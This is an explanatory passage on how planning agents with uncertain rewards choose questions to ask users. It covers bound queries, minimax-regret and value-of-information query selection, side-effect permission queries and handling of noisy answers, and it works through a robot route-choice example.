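An agent that can question the user can choose what evidence it gets. Most of its uncertainty about the reward doesn't affect what it should do. The robot needs to know only whether w is above −0.6, the weight at which the two routes tie, so learning w to three decimal places would waste the user's time. Elicitation, or drawing preferences out of a person, therefore tries to shrink the feasible set only where this lowers regret.

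### Bound queries and the standard gamble

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which have the form "Is r(s,a) ≥ b?", where b lies between the current bounds on that reward. A yes raises the lower bound to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b. Answering a bound query is easier than giving the exact reward, but the user still has to know what a reward of b means.

Decision analysts avoid this problem with a standard gamble, which asks the user to choose between a sure outcome and a lottery. Suppose that nothing happening is worth 0 and a particular delay is worth −3. To find out whether w ≥ −1.5, the agent asks whether the user would prefer the robot crossing one grass cell for sure or a fair coin toss between nothing happening and the delay. The toss is worth −1.5 on average, so a user who prefers the grass cell has w ≥ −1.5. In general, to test whether w ≥ b with reference outcomes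 worth l and u, where l < u, the lottery gives the better outcome probability (b − l)/(u − l). For b = −0.6 in this example, that probability is 0.8.

The reference outcomes also fix the unit and zero point of the reward, which demonstrations and trajectory comparisons often leave undetermined. But this works only if users' choices under risk follow expected-utility theory.

Bound queries do not prevent users from confusing immediate reward with long-term value, as Regan and Boutilier acknowledge. Someone who likes the shortcut because it is quick may say that the grass itself is acceptable. Asking which route the user prefers avoids this confusion, and here it is equivalent to asking "Is w ≥ −0.6?". Whole policies are hard to compare in larger problems, so Regan and Boutilier suggest showing summaries, such as how many grass cells each policy would cross. In *Interactive Value Iteration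 for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini (2013) have a tutor compare sequences of rewards. Their algorithm queries the tutor during planning, and only when it needs a comparison that it cannot work out itself.

### Two rules for picking the next question

Regan and Boutilier give two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. Both start from the gap between the largest and smallest feasible values:

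Δ(s,a) = max over r in R of r(s,a) − min over r in R of r(s,a)

"Halve largest gap" picks the state-action pair with the largest Δ(s,a). "Current solution" picks the pair that maximises

max{ f(s,a)Δ(s,a), g(s,a)Δ(s,a) }

where f is the minimax-regret policy and g is the rival policy that gives f its largest regret. Both rules then set b to the midpoint of the interval, so either answer halves it.

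Suppose a third route runs through a flower bed. The reward for trampling the flowers lies between −8 and −4, and the route is worse than the road at every value in that range. The gap for the flowers is 4, compared with 3 for the grass. Under the largest-gap rule, the first question is about the flowers, and later questions alternate between the grass and the flowers. The current-solution rule never leads to a question about the flowers because neither f nor g passes through them.

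The current-solution rule also has weaknesses. If the reward for reaching the goal is very uncertain and both f and g collect it, its weighted gap is large. But the reward cancels out of r·g − r·f, so learning it does not help. Weighting the gap by the difference between f and g would avoid this. The rule can also miss a good question. Suppose a robot that cannot randomise can choose a road worth 4, a second route worth between −20 and 10, or a third worth between −90 and 9. It takes the road, where its maximum regret is 6, against the second route, so the rule gives the third route no weight. Yet if the robot learned that the third route was worth at least 8, it could take that route with a maximum regret of 2.

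With a single unknown, both rules select the question of whether w ≥ −1.5. If the answer is no, the road is best for every remaining weight and the regret is zero. If the answer is yes, w lies in [−1.5, 0], and a robot that crosses with probability x has regret 6(1 − x) at w = 0 and 9x at w = −1.5. The maximum regret is smallest at x = 0.4, where both equal 3.6. Asking whether w ≥ −0.6 instead would leave zero regret whichever way the user answers.

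If the user doesn't mind the grass at all, the midpoint rule needs three questions, at −1.5, −0.75 and −0.375, and the regret falls from 4.8 to 3.6, then 1.2, then zero. A better threshold is easy to find here only because everything else is certain. If the road could be worth anything from 2 to 6, the break-even weight could be anywhere from −0.8 to −0.4, and no single question about w would determine the best route. The midpoint rule needs some extra questions but avoids searching for good thresholds.

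### Tests with simulated users

Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A program that knew the true rewards, which were hidden from the agent, answered every question correctly. With the current-solution rule, the maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward, while the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Most state-action pairs got no questions, while a few got as many as eight. The largest-gap rule cut the intervals' total length to 15.6% of the original but lowered regret more slowly.

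In the computing example, a manager divides resources between two servers as demand changes, and there are 900 state-action pairs. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which involved about 12% of the pairs. The structure of the problem helped, because each server's utility never falls when it gets more resources and the servers' utilities add up. The servers would answer the questions in this setting, and each answer would require heavy optimisation and simulation, so asking fewer questions is useful even when no person has to answer them.

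For comparison, Regan and Boutilier let maximin choose the policy and weighted the gaps by how often that policy visits each pair. In the server problem, the maximin version asked about 68% of the pairs. On the random MDPs, the regret-based version had lower regret, and after the first few questions it also had a better worst-case value, which is what maximin maximises.

The crossing example suggests why maximin is a poor way to choose questions. The maximin robot takes the road, which touches no grass, so the grass gets a weight of zero and the robot never asks about it. If the grass is harmless, the robot will lose 6 points on every trip. Minimax regret measures what a rival policy could gain, which shows that the robot needs to find out whether the grass is harmless.

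### When to stop

A regret-based agent can stop asking questions once its maximum regret is below a tolerance τ set by the designer. On the random MDPs, an agent using the current-solution rule found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but it needed more questions to prove that the policy was near-optimal.

If the agent uses only part of the list of nondominated policies, Regan and Boutilier have it stop asking questions only when the calculated regret plus the possible error ε is below τ. In their dementia-care model, this bound fell to 20% of its initial level after about 12 questions when the list was updated during questioning, and after almost 35 when the list was fixed. An agent that uses the largest-gap rule can skip most of the regret calculations, because it needs them only to decide when to stop.

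The dementia-care model has about 3,000 state-action pairs but only 12 unknowns, because its reward is a sum of separate terms for finishing the task, making progress, delay and how intrusive the prompt is.

The lecture slides *CSC2534 Lecture3* (Boutilier, 2014) illustrate the saving with cars that differ in colour, body type and power. Ten local scores and three weights are enough to rate all 36 combinations. For example, a red two-door car with 280 horsepower gets 0.2 · 1 + 0.3 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.85. The agent can learn the local scores by asking about one attribute at a time. It needs questions that compare attributes only to learn the weights.

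An additive score is right only if the attributes don't interact, meaning that the user is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginal probabilities for each attribute. Someone who wants power only in a two-door car would not be indifferent. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) covers such cases with a sum of terms that may each depend on several attributes, and presents questions designed for this form. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) develops rules for selecting questions when the reward in an MDP is additive.

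### Asking about side effects

A designer may leave a consideration out of the reward. For example, someone who sends a robot to turn off a switch may not think to mention the carpet on the way. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) have the robot treat every unmentioned feature as locked, meaning that it must not change the feature until the user allows it. The robot may ask the user once about at most k features.

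Most features are not worth asking about. A feature is relevant only if some combination of answers would lead the robot to change it. For example, the robot doesn't need to ask about a door that lies on no useful path. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm finds the relevant features by planning as if the robot may change any feature, then forbidding changes to the features that the plan changes and planning again.

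Regret here applies to questions instead of policies. A question's maximum regret is the most that the robot could lose by asking it instead of another question of the same size. Suppose the robot may ask about two carpets. A path over carpets 1 and 2 is worth 10, a path over only carpet 1 or only carpet 3 is worth 8, and the path that touches no carpet is worth 0. A greedy robot asks about carpets 1 and 2, because the best path needs both. If the user would allow only carpet 3, the robot loses 8. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 can lose at most 2, which happens if the user would have allowed carpets 1 and 2.

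In 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten carpets, the greedy rule often found the best question when k was small. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When Zhang and colleagues assigned probabilities to the answers and measured expected regret, the minimax-regret question still did better than the greedy one unless permission was very likely or very unlikely.

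If the robot starts without a known safe path, it needs a different method. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, minimise the expected number of questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none exists. In their example, one path changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free to change with probability 0.5, and the others with probability 0.6. Starting with the feature most likely to be free takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7, because both paths are ruled out if that feature is not free.

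### Advice about actions

Users may find it easier to correct an agent's action than to judge the numerical reward of a state. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) compares bound queries with advice of the form "in this state, take this action". The experiments used simulated users and random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, and measured both the maximum regret over the feasible set of rewards and the regret under the user's true reward.

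Bound queries quickly lowered the maximum regret, while advice did worse on that measure than no advice. The result for advice is odd, because shrinking the feasible set cannot raise its minimax regret if the calculation is exact and uses the same starting states. Advice did better than bound queries on actual regret, bringing the agent close to the user's preferred policy much faster. An agent can therefore act well long before it can prove that it does, so a designer who stops on a worst-case bound will ask more questions than one who only wants a good policy.

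Advice also helped more when it came one piece at a time. Fewer than ten pieces, each given in response to the agent's latest policy, did better than an average of 17 pieces of action advice given all at once. Benavent and Zanuttini also tried having users add a reason, the outcome they hoped for. A driver might say "take road Y, so that I can see the canyon". Without the reason, a navigation system might take road Y and then switch back to the faster road before the canyon. On the random MDPs, reasons helped a lot when all the advice came at once but made little difference when it came step by step.

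### What an answer is worth to a Bayesian

An agent with a posterior can put a price on a question before asking it. If answer a has probability P(a) and changes the mean reward from r̄ to r̄ₐ, the question's expected value of information is

Σₐ P(a) V*(r̄ₐ) − V*(r̄)

A risk-neutral agent should ask a question when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the question's cost in units of reward. Under the two-point posterior, asking whether w ≥ −0.6 reveals w, so the question is worth 2.4. The same question lowers the minimax regret by 4.8, the most that perfect information could be worth under any prior on the interval. If a question costs 3, the minimax-regret robot asks it. The Bayesian robot takes the shortcut without asking, because it expects 7 from the shortcut and 9.4 − 3 = 6.4 from asking.

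The Bayesian robot is sometimes more willing to ask than the set-based robot. Asking whether w ≥ −1.5 also separates 0 from −3, so this question too is worth 2.4 to the Bayesian robot, but it lowers the minimax regret by only 1.2, from 4.8 to 3.6. If this is the only question available and asking it costs 2, the Bayesian robot asks it and the set-based robot does not.

A question can halve the uncertainty about the reward and still be worth nothing if no answer would change the robot's decision. Under a uniform prior over [−3, 0], the robot takes the road. If it learns that w ≥ −1.5, the mean becomes −0.75 and the shortcut is worth 2.5 on average, so the robot still takes the road. Asking whether w ≥ −0.6 is worth 0.6. Yet information gain, the expected reduction in entropy, is higher for the first question, at 1 bit against 0.72. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) chooses questions by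 information gain about the true reward. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) seeks a policy with a high return, so it chooses questions to learn about the differences in return between good candidate policies. This would stop the robot from asking about the flower bed, but the robot would still choose the first question about w, because the difference between the routes, 6 + 10w, carries the same information as w.

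The value-of-information rule is weak because it looks only one question ahead. Under the uniform prior, the question at −1.5 is worth nothing by itself, but following a yes with a question at −0.75 makes the pair worth 0.56. An agent that requires every question to have immediate value would never ask the first one.

Several methods accept this weakness to keep the calculation manageable. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates the value of knowing each reward exactly, ignoring any later questions. This value is zero for rewards in states that the agent cannot avoid, which fixes the current-solution rule's problem with the goal. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) has a robot consider several pairs of actions while it works, and ask a person to choose between the actions in the most valuable pair only if that query's value exceeds a threshold.

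Instead of asking, the robot may be able to start and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the expected benefit of a later correction in the value of acting now. Suppose a user who minds the grass stops the robot after one cell, and the robot then takes the road for a total of 4 − 3 = 1. Acting now is worth 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 1 = 9.1, so asking first is worth only 0.3 instead of 2.4. Asking first matters most when the user cannot step in or the damage happens immediately.

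*Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (Delage and Mannor, 2007) extends the percentile criterion to problems where the designer can use money, time or computing effort to reduce uncertainty in the parameters. According to Regan and Boutilier, the method uses sampling to approximate the expected value of a noisy observation of one reward.

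Percentile guarantees are awkward measures of the value of information. At 90% confidence, the shortcut guarantees 10 before the robot asks anything. If the robot learns w, its guarantee will be 10 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, or 9.4 on average. The answer therefore seems to have a value of −0.6, although it lets the robot avoid a possible −20. At 95% confidence, the average guarantee rises from 4 to 9.4, so the same answer seems to have a value of 5.4. A designer is better off valuing questions by expected value or regret, even when using a percentile to choose the policy later.

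### Wrong and noisy answers

A wrong answer to a bound query always cuts the true reward out of the feasible set. If a user has an independent 5% chance of answering each question wrongly, 100 questions will produce about five wrong answers, and the chance of none is 0.6%. Regan and Boutilier's question counts come from simulated users who never erred, so they are best-case figures for real people.

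The agent may never detect a wrong answer. Each new threshold lies inside the current interval, so either answer leaves some feasible rewards and no contradiction can appear. To catch mistakes, the designer has to use some questions on thresholds that earlier answers supposedly settled.

Efficient questions are also vulnerable to wrong answers. If w = −3 and the user wrongly says yes to "Is w ≥ −0.6?", the robot takes the shortcut and loses 24. Under the midpoint rule, a wrong yes at −1.5 leads to another question at −0.75. A truthful no to this seemingly wasteful question corrects the mistake and sends the robot to the road.

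Errors do less harm when they come from indecision. A user with w = −0.7 might easily give the wrong answer at −0.6, but the shortcut is then only 1 point worse than the road. Regan and Boutilier let users answer "not sure", and then keep only rewards within a small distance of the threshold. If that distance is 0.1, answering "not sure" at −0.6 leaves the interval [−0.7, −0.5] and a minimax regret of only 0.5.

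They leave mistaken answers to future work, suggesting looser constraints and an analysis of how sensitive the regret is to each answer. If the robot allows a margin of 0.3, a yes at −0.6 means only that w ≥ −0.9, and a no means only that w ≤ −0.3. The minimax regret is then 2 after a yes and about 2.7 after a no, instead of zero. The margin allows for small errors but not for a user who misunderstands the question.

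A Bayesian agent can account for the error rate when it values a question. With an error rate of 10%, the question "Is w ≥ −0.6?" is worth 1.62 under the two-point posterior, compared with 2.4 if answers are always correct. At 25% it is worth 0.45. Above about 31% it is worth nothing, because the robot would take the shortcut even after a "no". Information gain needs a similar correction. *Active Inverse Reward Design* subtracts the uncertainty that would remain about the user's answer if the agent knew the true reward. Without that term, the agent would favour questions that people answer almost at random.
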